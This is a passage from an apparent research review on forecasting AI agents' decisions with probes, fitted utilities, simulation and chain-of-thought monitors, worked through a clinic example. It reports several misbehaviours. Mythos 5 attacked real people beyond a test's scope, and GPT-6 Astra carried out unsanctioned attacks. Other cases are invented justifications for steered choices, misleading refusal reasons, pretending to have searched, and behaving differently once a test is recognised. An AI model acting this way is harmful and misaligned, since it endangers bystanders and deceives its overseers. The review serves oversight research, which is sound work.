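One method is to train a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts. The researcher records these activations in many cases, notes what the model eventually chose in each, and fits a classifier that predicts the choice in new cases. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a very simple version. It builds a direction the same way as a persona vector, but from cases that ended in "yes" and cases that ended in "no", and scores a new case by how closely its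 activation points in that direction. The options were in random order, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for the letter A.

Every run of the same prompt starts from the same activations, so the noise ceiling limits a probe applied at the start just as it limits a fitted equation.

Forced answering requires the ability to edit the model's reasoning, but not access to its activations. The researcher cuts the reasoning off after a given sentence, adds the end-of-reasoning marker and a phrase such as "So, the answer is:", and records the model's answer. Repeating this after every sentence produces a series of provisional answers. If the clinic's agent answers "stay silent" after each of the first four sentences and "warn her" after every later one, the fifth sentence probably changed its decision.

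A researcher can also resample by letting the model continue many times from the same partial trace. If the agent warns the sister in 10 of 20 fresh runs, but in 19 of 20 continuations of one particular opening, then that opening has almost settled the choice. Comparing the warning rates when the model continues from just before and just after a sentence shows how much that sentence contributed.

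### Whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how agents decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained probes on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted its decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four tests and above 0.90 in the fourth. Their accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The early prediction matched the one made at the end in more than 80% of cases.

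Some of this success may come from information anyone could read in the prompt. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Most people would expect the model to reply that it couldn't play music, and normally it did.

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal influences the decision by steering the models along the difference between the average activations for "tool" and "no tool". Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the set of requests. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. When steered, Qwen3-4B answered the "Baby Shark" request by setting the volume to 100, after reasoning that this must be what the user wanted. Two language models classified the responses, and they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on one of the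 sets. In 53 of these, they classified its reasoning as justifying the call with invented facts, settings or user wishes.

This shows that a model can write a fluent justification for a choice imposed on it. It is weaker evidence that models normally decide before they reason, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning turned on. On the same set, the strongest steering produced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning had no effect on the choice, turning it off should have made little difference.

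### Easy questions and hard ones

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Averaged over their datasets, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. But the average hides very different results for different tasks. These are the shares of cases in which the answer changed at least once, leaving out brief changes that soon reversed:

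| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1% | 4% |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 36% |
| Maths problems with numerical answers | 77% | 85% |

It is unclear where a dilemma would fall in this table. As with choosing a tool, the agent must pick one action from a short list. But the right tool is usually obvious from the request, while a dilemma is hard because each option has something in its favour.

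In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared a probe, forced answers and a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the reasoning so far and reported whether the model had settled on an answer.

The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux and mostly required recall. On these, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify the model's answer. On one history question, the probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

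The hard questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. On these, all three methods began close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the change in accuracy with each stretch of reasoning differed between the probe and the monitor by 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones, so on hard questions the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it formed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the contrast was smaller, with a difference of 0.435 on easy questions and 0.227 on hard ones.

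The easy questions probably exaggerate the probe's advantage over a reader. The monitor could reply that the reasoning did not yet indicate an answer, an option the researchers included to discourage it from working out the answer on its own. A reader free to guess would have known many of the answers from the question alone.

Visible doubt in the reasoning was also informative. DeepSeek-R1's responses to the easy questions contained 2.0 changes of direction per hundred steps, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, when the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5 when it did. If the clinic's agent keeps reconsidering, its choice is probably less certain than usual. However, the researchers found no consistent link between when a model wrote that it was reconsidering and when the probe's prediction changed.

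### Refusing a harmful request

Deciding whether to help with a suspicious request is closer to a dilemma, since refusing may protect someone or let down an innocent user. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters on thousands of harmful and harmless requests in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* A probe on the model's activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. A classifier given only the first word did little better than chance.

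The researchers then ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without. The majority verdict was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request. Reasoning did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It made three models more compliant overall and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

A high share of unchanged verdicts is less surprising when a model nearly always does the same thing. Qwen3-8B complied with about 87% of the harmful requests and refused 6% of the harmless ones, so a forecaster who always predicted compliance would usually have been right. A majority verdict can also hide a large change. If reasoning raised the refusal rate for a prompt from 55% to 95%, the majority verdict would still be refusal, but a developer would care about the difference.

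Ri and colleagues also looked for the point in the reasoning after which the outcome rarely changes. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, generated eight final responses from each cut, and calculated:

variance = 4 × q × (1 − q)

q is the share of the eight responses that refuse. The variance is 1 when the responses split evenly and 0 when all or none of them refuse. After 20% of the reasoning, the average variance was below 0.2 for every model. A 95% to 5% split gives a variance of 0.19, so most outcomes were nearly certain by then.

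That places the decision in the first fifth of the reasoning or earlier, so the model may still have decided after it began to reason. Suppose the clinic's agent warns the sister in half of all runs, and the first few sentences of its reasoning always determine whether it does. The variance after those sentences would be zero, but nobody could have predicted the choice from the message. This pattern would help a monitor, which could read the first fifth of the reasoning and still have time to intervene.

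The most detailed test looked at points where the text switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one such change. Ri and colleagues generated 100 responses from just before each change and 100 from just after it, and found that 71% to 92% of the changes had no significant effect on whether the model refused. In most of these cases the model was already refusing or complying almost every time. When a change did have a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction the text implied 87% to 98% of the time, so a reader could usually tell which outcome it had made more likely.

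### When reasoning changes the choice

The clearest evidence that reasoning can change a choice comes from research on everyday language. If the clinic's instructions say that the agent may share some details of a record with relatives, most people will take this to mean that it must not share all of them. Logically, though, "some" is compatible with "all", so both readings are defensible, like the options in a dilemma.

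In *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), Kou, Yang and colleagues tested 40 open and seven closed reasoning models on sentences containing "some" or "or", changing only how much each model reasoned. Reasoning made the literal reading of "some" or "or" more common in 30 of the open models. It lowered Qwen3-32B's share of everyday readings by 51 percentage points for "some" and 47 for "or". GPT-5's shares were 21 and 19 points lower with high reasoning effort than with minimal effort.

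There were exceptions. Reasoning made both versions of DeepSeek-V4 less literal about "some". It also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less literal when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions, but more literal when they offered three options.

When forced to answer without reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave "some" its everyday meaning 36% of the time. This rose to 52% after 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1% by the end. In 67% of the traces, the model would have given the everyday reading at some early point but finally gave the literal one, so treating that early answer as its decision would have been wrong.

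Still, a forecaster wouldn't need to read the reasoning to predict these answers. If Qwen3-8B nearly always ends with the literal interpretation, a short record of its past answers with reasoning turned on is enough. Reasoning can have a large effect on a choice, but reading it adds very little to a forecast if that effect is the same every time.

Moral choices may be less uniform. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies models that act against their own moral judgement when the prompt gives them an incentive. In two models that showed this gap, thinking about the stakes before acting brought the action closer to the judgement. Thinking about something else for the same length had a smaller effect, so the content of the reasoning mattered. The study also compared decisions forced after 512 tokens with decisions after 2,048. They matched in 12 of 16 scenarios, and three of the four exceptions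 involved harm to a third party, as the clinic's case does. The changes went in both directions, which would make them harder to predict from a general rule, but four scenarios are too few to establish a pattern.

A model's style of moral reasoning seems to be a poor guide to what it will choose. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares models' reasoning about six dilemmas, most of them well known, with the actions they chose. It grades the reasoning by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, the highest of which involve reasoning from general principles. Nearly all the models broke a rule in three of the dilemmas and followed one in a fourth, and the stage of their reasoning did not determine the action. Knowing which dilemma a model faced would have helped a forecaster more than knowing how principled its argument sounded.

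### Why an early signal does not make the reasoning idle

A probe may learn that certain prompts lead to certain conclusions even if the model reaches those conclusions only by reasoning. Similarly, someone who knows that 17 × 23 is 391 can predict a calculator's answer, but the calculator still has to do the multiplication. To show that the reasoning doesn't affect the choice, researchers have to change or remove the reasoning and find that the choice stays the same.

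A probe may also be detecting what kind of question the model was given. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem, and after only four tokens of reasoning the AUC was 0.84. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. With those rates, knowing only which problems were easy would give an AUC of 0.77. The probe's AUC was 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones. Some signal therefore remains within each group, but much of the original 0.84 reflects the difficulty of the question.

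Because most cases are routine, a probe can also score well on average while failing on the dilemmas. In defence of reasoning models, Ri and colleagues argue that some requests are so clear that a model doesn't need to deliberate.

The clinic's manager cares less about whether the reasoning causes the choice than about whether she can predict the choice without it. If an early probe were very accurate, she could conclude that the message and the instructions contain most of the necessary information. She could not conclude that three or four coded facts are enough, because the probe uses thousands of numbers that the model computed from the full text. The probe also could not predict differences between runs of the same message, such as the changing beliefs in Smolin and Wilder's experiments.

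### Word counts against GPT-5.2

The most direct comparison of simple classifiers with a strong reader comes from a 2026 project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that require inferring something about a model from its reasoning or from a conversation. Eight of the tasks concern Qwen3-32B and one concerns Gemma 3 27B.

For most tasks, the comparison was between simpler methods (three kinds of probe and a word-frequency model) and four versions of a GPT-5.2 monitor. The word-frequency model is a logistic regression on how often each word appears in the text, with more weight on rarer words. Each monitor read the text and gave either a verdict or a score from 0 to 100, with or without a few labelled examples. The best simpler method beat the best monitor on six of the nine tasks.

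To check that the classifiers had not merely learned quirks of one dataset, the researchers also tested them on material unlike their training data, for example by training on ethical dilemmas and testing on maths puzzles. Many of the advantages disappeared:

| Question about the model | Result on unfamiliar material |
|---|---|
| Will it stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | Probes had AUCs above 0.90; monitors did worse than chance |
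| Will Gemma use a command to delete itself in its next reply? | Two kinds of probe did best, but monitors that gave scores had similar AUCs |
| Will this reasoning make it report more or less confidence? | All methods were close to chance |
| Did it agree only because the user had stated a view? | Probes and monitors fell to chance; word frequencies lost the least accuracy |
| Did it follow a professor's hint? | Best probe 0.67, monitor without examples 0.46, word frequencies 0.40 |
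| Is this answer unusual for this question? | Most methods were barely above chance |

Scores for the professor's hint are measured in g-mean², where random guessing gives 0.25. On familiar material, the monitors scored 0.77 on that task, compared with 0.66 for a linear probe. The monitors and probes both scored about 0.8 at detecting agreement with the user.

The probes' largest lead, in predicting whether Qwen would soon stop reasoning, is less impressive than it looks. The test had only 58 cases, and the probes were trained on about 46,000 examples, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful of examples or none. GPT-5.2 predicted "yes" for between 93% and 100% of the unfamiliar cases, although the correct answer was "no" for half of them. Someone who had seen a few hundred outcomes would have corrected that bias. Ivanova and colleagues tried only one monitor model, at medium effort and with a few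 versions of the prompt, and they don't claim that another monitor would fail.

They also chose the tasks because GPT-5.2 did poorly on them, so "six out of nine" is weak evidence of how often simple methods would win on tasks chosen some other way. They wanted to give researchers hard problems for developing better tools, not to compare the methods fairly, and they say that most of the tasks don't resemble real deployments.

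The classifiers also used the same text as the monitors, or activations from it, rather than a record of past choices. Their success therefore supports using simple statistical methods, but not ignoring the reasoning. On the first task, the reasoning and its activations contained predictive information that GPT-5.2 failed to use.

The task about unusual answers, which used mostly moral dilemmas, shows more clearly how a record of past choices can help. When asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting, for example, Qwen3-32B said yes in 77% of runs. Each method saw the reasoning from one run and had to judge whether it led to the common answer or the rare one. Reading that reasoning barely helped, but ten earlier answers to the sibling question would show a majority for "yes" about 94% of the time. The manager has no such record, however, for a dilemma the agent has never faced.

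### Detecting an answer that came from a hint

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) also compares probes with a monitor, here for detecting motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts a suggested answer and then argues for it as if it had reached it independently. Mirtaheri and Belkin asked three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They labelled a model's reasoning motivated if it switched to the hinted answer, and aligned if it would have given that answer anyway. The written reasoning can look the same in both cases, so they compared probes with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the hinted prompt, the full reasoning and the answer.

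A probe applied before the reasoning separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading everything. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a smaller one for Llama-3.1-8B. A harder version of the early test also included cases in which the model would resist the hint, and the probe's AUC on it was between 0.65 and 0.82.

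The comparison favours the probes. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed every trace that explicitly mentioned the hint, which are the easiest cases for a reader. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small, cheap model with no training on the task, while the probes learned from thousands of labelled cases. The result shows that activations can reveal an influence the text leaves out, but a stronger monitor might have noticed more.

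In one test with Qwen3-8B, a probe of the model's activations could recover the answer suggested by a hint with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end, even though the text never mentioned the hint. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hinted answer as it approaches its conclusion. If so, a probe applied only to the middle of the reasoning could miss the hint's influence.

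The clinic could also use Mirtaheri and Belkin's way of labelling cases to find out whether a nurse's request had prompted a warning. It would run the agent with and without the request and compare the results. This requires neither activations nor anyone to interpret the reasoning.

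## Whether fitted models hold up in new situations

Most of the fitted models described so far were tested on cases much like the ones used to fit them. For example, Freedman and Toni's equations forecast choices between new pairs of drugs, but every pair differed on the same four attributes, whereas the mail a clinic receives varies less predictably. A distribution shift is a difference in kind between the cases used to fit a model and the cases it forecasts. An important fact that no feature covers, like the professor's broken leg, is only one example.

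The clinic manager's record could mislead her in at least four ways. Patients may word a familiar kind of threat differently, or write about a topic that has never come up. The record may consist of the agent's answers to questions, while the agent's job is to act. The supplier may also replace the model. Fitted models have predicted choices fairly well with new wording and new topics, but much less well when they were fitted to answers and used to predict actions.

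### New wording and new topics

Rewording the questions hardly changed GPT-4o's fitted utilities, and Smolin and Wilder's two-number equation worked in domains it had not been fitted on. In ALMANACS, the regression predicted answers to questions containing unfamiliar phrases better than the average of the training answers did. But the models gave short answers in all these tests, whereas agents often write long ones.

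*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compares the values that five families of small models expressed in short and long answers to the DailyDilemmas cases. In the short answers, the model chose between two actions. Revealing an illness, for example, might express honesty and courage, while hiding it might express privacy and independence. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values, and rated the values with an algorithm designed for players of online team games. In the long answers, the model gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred most, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

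The ratings from short and long answers were only weakly correlated, though training the models to be assistants strengthened the correlation a little. The long answers were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and automation, so testing an agent on one topic may not show how stable its values are on another.

These results suggest that an agent's one-word answers may not show what it will emphasise in a letter. They are weaker evidence about choices, because a model may put an argument first for reasons other than the argument's importance. Some of the mismatch is also noise, since OLMo-7B's long answers were inconsistent even between repeated runs with the same prompts. The models had at most nine billion parameters and are far behind today's systems.

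### Preferred outcomes did not improve the work

We might expect an agent to work harder for outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had. Some outcomes were numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality, or among animals of a given species. Others were government policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and type of outcome.

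The researchers then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether this outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models that could not see the promised outcomes judged which text in each pair was better, reading the pair in both orders. There were 8,400 pairs.

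Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether other changes to the prompt would affect the quality of the work:

| Difference between the two prompts | Text counted as the winner | Win rate, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| With or without a plea to try hard | With the plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
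| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea to try hard improved it in 25 of them, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognize it.

Several other explanations also failed. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, so the rewards were probably not just too similar. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. The models were not already doing their best, because the plea had easily improved on the ordinary prompt, while texts written for a preferred outcome were no better than those written with the ordinary prompt. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and the interval does not rule out a small effect.

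The fitted utilities predicted choices very well, and the writing tasks did not test that, because they never asked the models to choose between outcomes. The tasks tested whether a ranking fitted to choices also predicts effort, and it did not. Even on the writing tasks, a very simple statistical forecast would have worked. A forecast that always picked the text whose prompt included the plea would have been right about 77% of the time when there was a winner. But finding this pattern would have required a record of the models' writing, because it could not be inferred from the utilities.

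The clinic's dilemma falls between these two tests. The agent chooses between two outcomes, which favours predicting from the utilities, but it does so by acting in the middle of a job rather than by stating which outcome it prefers.

### Advice, refusals and games

A study from AISI tested a wider range of behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. They then checked whether the ranking predicted what the models did in separate conversations:

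| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to give to | Rank correlation with preferences of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relationship in two |
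| Using tools to complete longer tasks for an entity's benefit | No detectable effect |

The ranking better predicted behaviour that was closer to the original question. The highest correlations are the least surprising, because recommending an entity is almost the same task as preferring it. In the reading test, even the model with the strongest relationship got only about 64 more of 9,427 questions right for its favourite entities than for its least favourite. The longer tasks involved only ten entities, too few to rule out small effects. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum throughout.

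Models sometimes gave misleading reasons for refusing. In the reading test, some models said that helping would be cheating, even when their pattern of refusals suggested that they were refusing because of the entity. Anyone who believed the stated reason would have expected the model to refuse for every entity, but a record of its refusals would have shown that they varied by entity.

Forecasts of a model's choices can also be less accurate when they are fitted to its answers but applied to its actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted only to answers to predict how games would end. It compared the forecasts with the results for the final round, when players have no later moves to plan for. The two differed most consistently in how much money the model won for itself. For the partner's winnings and the effect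 on the environment, the gap depended on the game and the model. An analyst would therefore need to check an equation fitted to answers against some real play before trusting it.

### When a model's judgement did not predict its actions

The most serious example of a gap between answers and actions began with an accident during a test in July 2026. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

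AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They also found that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. They found similar results in models from other developers.

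If an analyst had asked Mythos 5 about such cases in March and fitted an equation to its answers, harming a real person would have had a large negative weight, and the equation would have predicted few attacks. In an equation fitted to the replayed runs, telling the model that the target was real would have had almost no weight. Stated beliefs predicted behaviour much better in Smolin and Wilder's study, but there the models only had to answer yes or no, whereas Mythos 5 was in the middle of a long task with a goal to reach.

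The model's reasoning could also have misled a forecaster into expecting the attacks to stop once the model was told that its targets were real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. Correcting it did not make the attacks less common, so either the belief mattered less than the reasoning suggested, or the model did not believe the correction.

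### Forecasting a new version

Updates can make this sort of behaviour more or less common. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. An analyst with weights fitted last year could not have used a general rule to predict both changes.

OpenAI has tested a way to forecast a new model's rate of misbehaviour without fitting weights or interpreting past reasoning. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A separate model checks each reply for misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers test the forecast by applying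 the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. Most of the simulation's frequency forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure.

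The simulation did much less well when compared with a forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as frequent as before. That forecast is about the simplest fitted model possible, with one number for each kind. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation is therefore most useful when an update changes the model's behaviour, but nobody knows beforehand which updates will.

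The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. When they removed this source of error, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users wrote about mattered less than the quality of the simulation, at least between these similar models.

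The clinic could do something similar by running a new model on last year's mail. But its agent opens records and sends messages, and a test must not send real letters. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another language model made up the result of each action. To do this, it used the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past results of similar actions and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

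The same study includes a small test of whether reading the reasoning improves forecasts of misaligned behaviour. The test used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of OpenAI's own data. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the new model's reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in the record

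A simulation can count only the failures that occur in its sample. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A fitted equation has the same problem. If the agent has never sent a patient's whole record to a stranger, there are no examples of that failure to use in estimating the weights.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring how close each test case comes to failure. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A message that leads to a leak in one run out of a thousand will usually look harmless if the clinic runs it once, but it is much riskier than a message with a chance of one in a billion. Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest messages, so the researchers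 study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. They assume that

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, and c and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose that among the clinic's messages, one in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The value of −ln Q then falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase, the forecast is:

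| Number of messages | −ln Q | Chance of a leak from the riskiest message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

So the clinic could learn from 1,000 messages that a serious leak is likely enough to worry about in 100,000 messages, even if no leak occurred in an ordinary test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models that are now old. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Running each query thousands of times would have been expensive,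 so for most of these tests they calculated the probability of a particular harmful text, or of a key word in it, directly from the model's output probabilities.

This is good accuracy for events that haven't happened yet, but the method assumes future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. It can predict what happens when the clinic gets a hundred times as much mail of the same kind, but not what happens when patients start writing about something new.

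### When the model recognises a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It said yes for at least 98.9% of records from every group of traditional tests, but for only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, seem to have driven most of these judgements. The model may not always notice a test when nobody asks. But in tests designed to reveal scheming, it mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of its chains of thought, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

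For a fitted model, this is a distribution shift that the analyst can't see. If the language model recognised every test in the data, the analyst can't estimate how much recognition affected its choices, and the effect becomes part of the fitted model's baseline. Suppose the clinic's agent improperly shares a record in 5% of test cases, and recognising the test lowers its log-odds of sharing by 2. In real mail with the same features, it would share the record 28% of the time. Collecting more test cases would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

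Reading the reasoning has one advantage, because the model may write that it suspects a test. The analyst could add this as a feature and compare the runs in which the model mentions a test with the rest. But a model can recognise a test without writing so, and it can also mistake a real situation for a test. Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a simulation while its actions were affecting real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

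Using real conversations avoids much of the problem. GPT-5.2 identified 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same percentage as for real conversations. The clinic's old mail should have a similar advantage over dilemmas invented by a researcher, provided the simulated records and replies also look real.

The newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, but more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. An equation fitted to these simulations would forecast the same low attack rate under either explanation. That forecast is reasonable for real work if training explains the improvement, but if recognition does, the models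 might attack more often outside the test.

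## What this means for monitoring the chain of thought

Suppose someone ran the full contest and a fitted equation predicted a frontier model's choices in new dilemmas better than experts who had studied its reasoning did. The clinic's manager might conclude that her agent's reasoning contains no useful information, that it is worth reading only when a message is unusual, or that the result is irrelevant to monitoring. How much she spends on monitoring would depend on which conclusion she draws, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

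### What a win for the equation would show

The equation could be more accurate overall even if the reasoning were informative, because a reader of the reasoning can still be right where the equation is wrong. Suppose the equation is right in 80% of dilemmas and the reader in 70%. Suppose also that in 10% of dilemmas, the reasoning includes a decisive fact that the equation has no feature for, and that the reader is right in 95% of those dilemmas and the equation in 50%. Using the reader for those dilemmas and the equation for the rest gives 84.5% accuracy, better than either alone.

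Monitoring may also fail because the monitor reads the reasoning poorly. Anwar and colleagues distinguish three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may omit the information needed to predict the behaviour, the information may be present but hard to understand, or it may be clear and the monitor may still make the wrong prediction. Only in the first case is the reasoning uninformative. Simple classifiers beat GPT-5.2 at reading traces, and in at least one of the tasks the text contained information that GPT-5.2 failed to use.

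There is more support for the view that reading the reasoning is redundant in routine cases, such as requests for appointments. But the manager would have to know which cases are routine, and the equation's confidence is a poor guide because its forecast is the same whether or not the patient mentions that he is parked outside his sister's house. The agent can also do harm during routine work. It might attach the wrong patient's record to an appointment letter, even though nothing in the incoming message suggested a problem.

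The best-supported view is that forecasting and monitoring are different jobs. An equation estimates how often the agent does something in a given kind of situation, while a monitor has to find the particular run in which it happens. Even in the riskiest situations, the chance of a seriously harmful act is usually far below 50%, so an equation that always predicts the likelier outcome will almost never predict such an act. It could predict choices in closely balanced dilemmas better than someone reading the chain of thought, and still miss every act the monitor is meant to catch.

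### One harmful act in 10,000

When harmful acts are rare, a forecaster that catches none of them can be more accurate than a monitor that catches most of them. If an agent handles a million messages and does something seriously harmful in 100 of them, a forecaster that always predicts "harmless" is right 99.99% of the time. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones has an accuracy of only 99.0%.

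The Brier score is not much better at distinguishing them. A forecast of 0.01% for every message scores 0.0001, and a perfect forecaster would score 0, an improvement of only 0.0001. Almost all the messages are harmless, so average scores mostly measure performance on those.

The monitor has a problem of its own. It raises 80 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.8% of its alerts are right. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend 840 hours to find 80 harmful acts, or more than ten hours for each. The calculation is easier to follow in odds:

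odds after an alert = odds before × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

Even after an alert, the chance that the agent has done harm is less than one in a hundred. An alert is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of harm by 80, the ratio of the monitor's catch rate to its false-alarm rate. But those odds were only 1 to 9,999 before the alert.

### Using the forecast to sort the alerts

A fitted model can help by picking out situations in which harm is more likely. Suppose the agent does harm once in 100 runs in those situations. The odds of harm are then 1 to 99 before an alert and 80 to 99 after one, so about 45% of the alerts are right. Without the fitted model, the monitor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% to be right as often.

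How much this helps also depends on how many of the harmful acts occur in those situations. If they contain 60 of the 100, the figures are:

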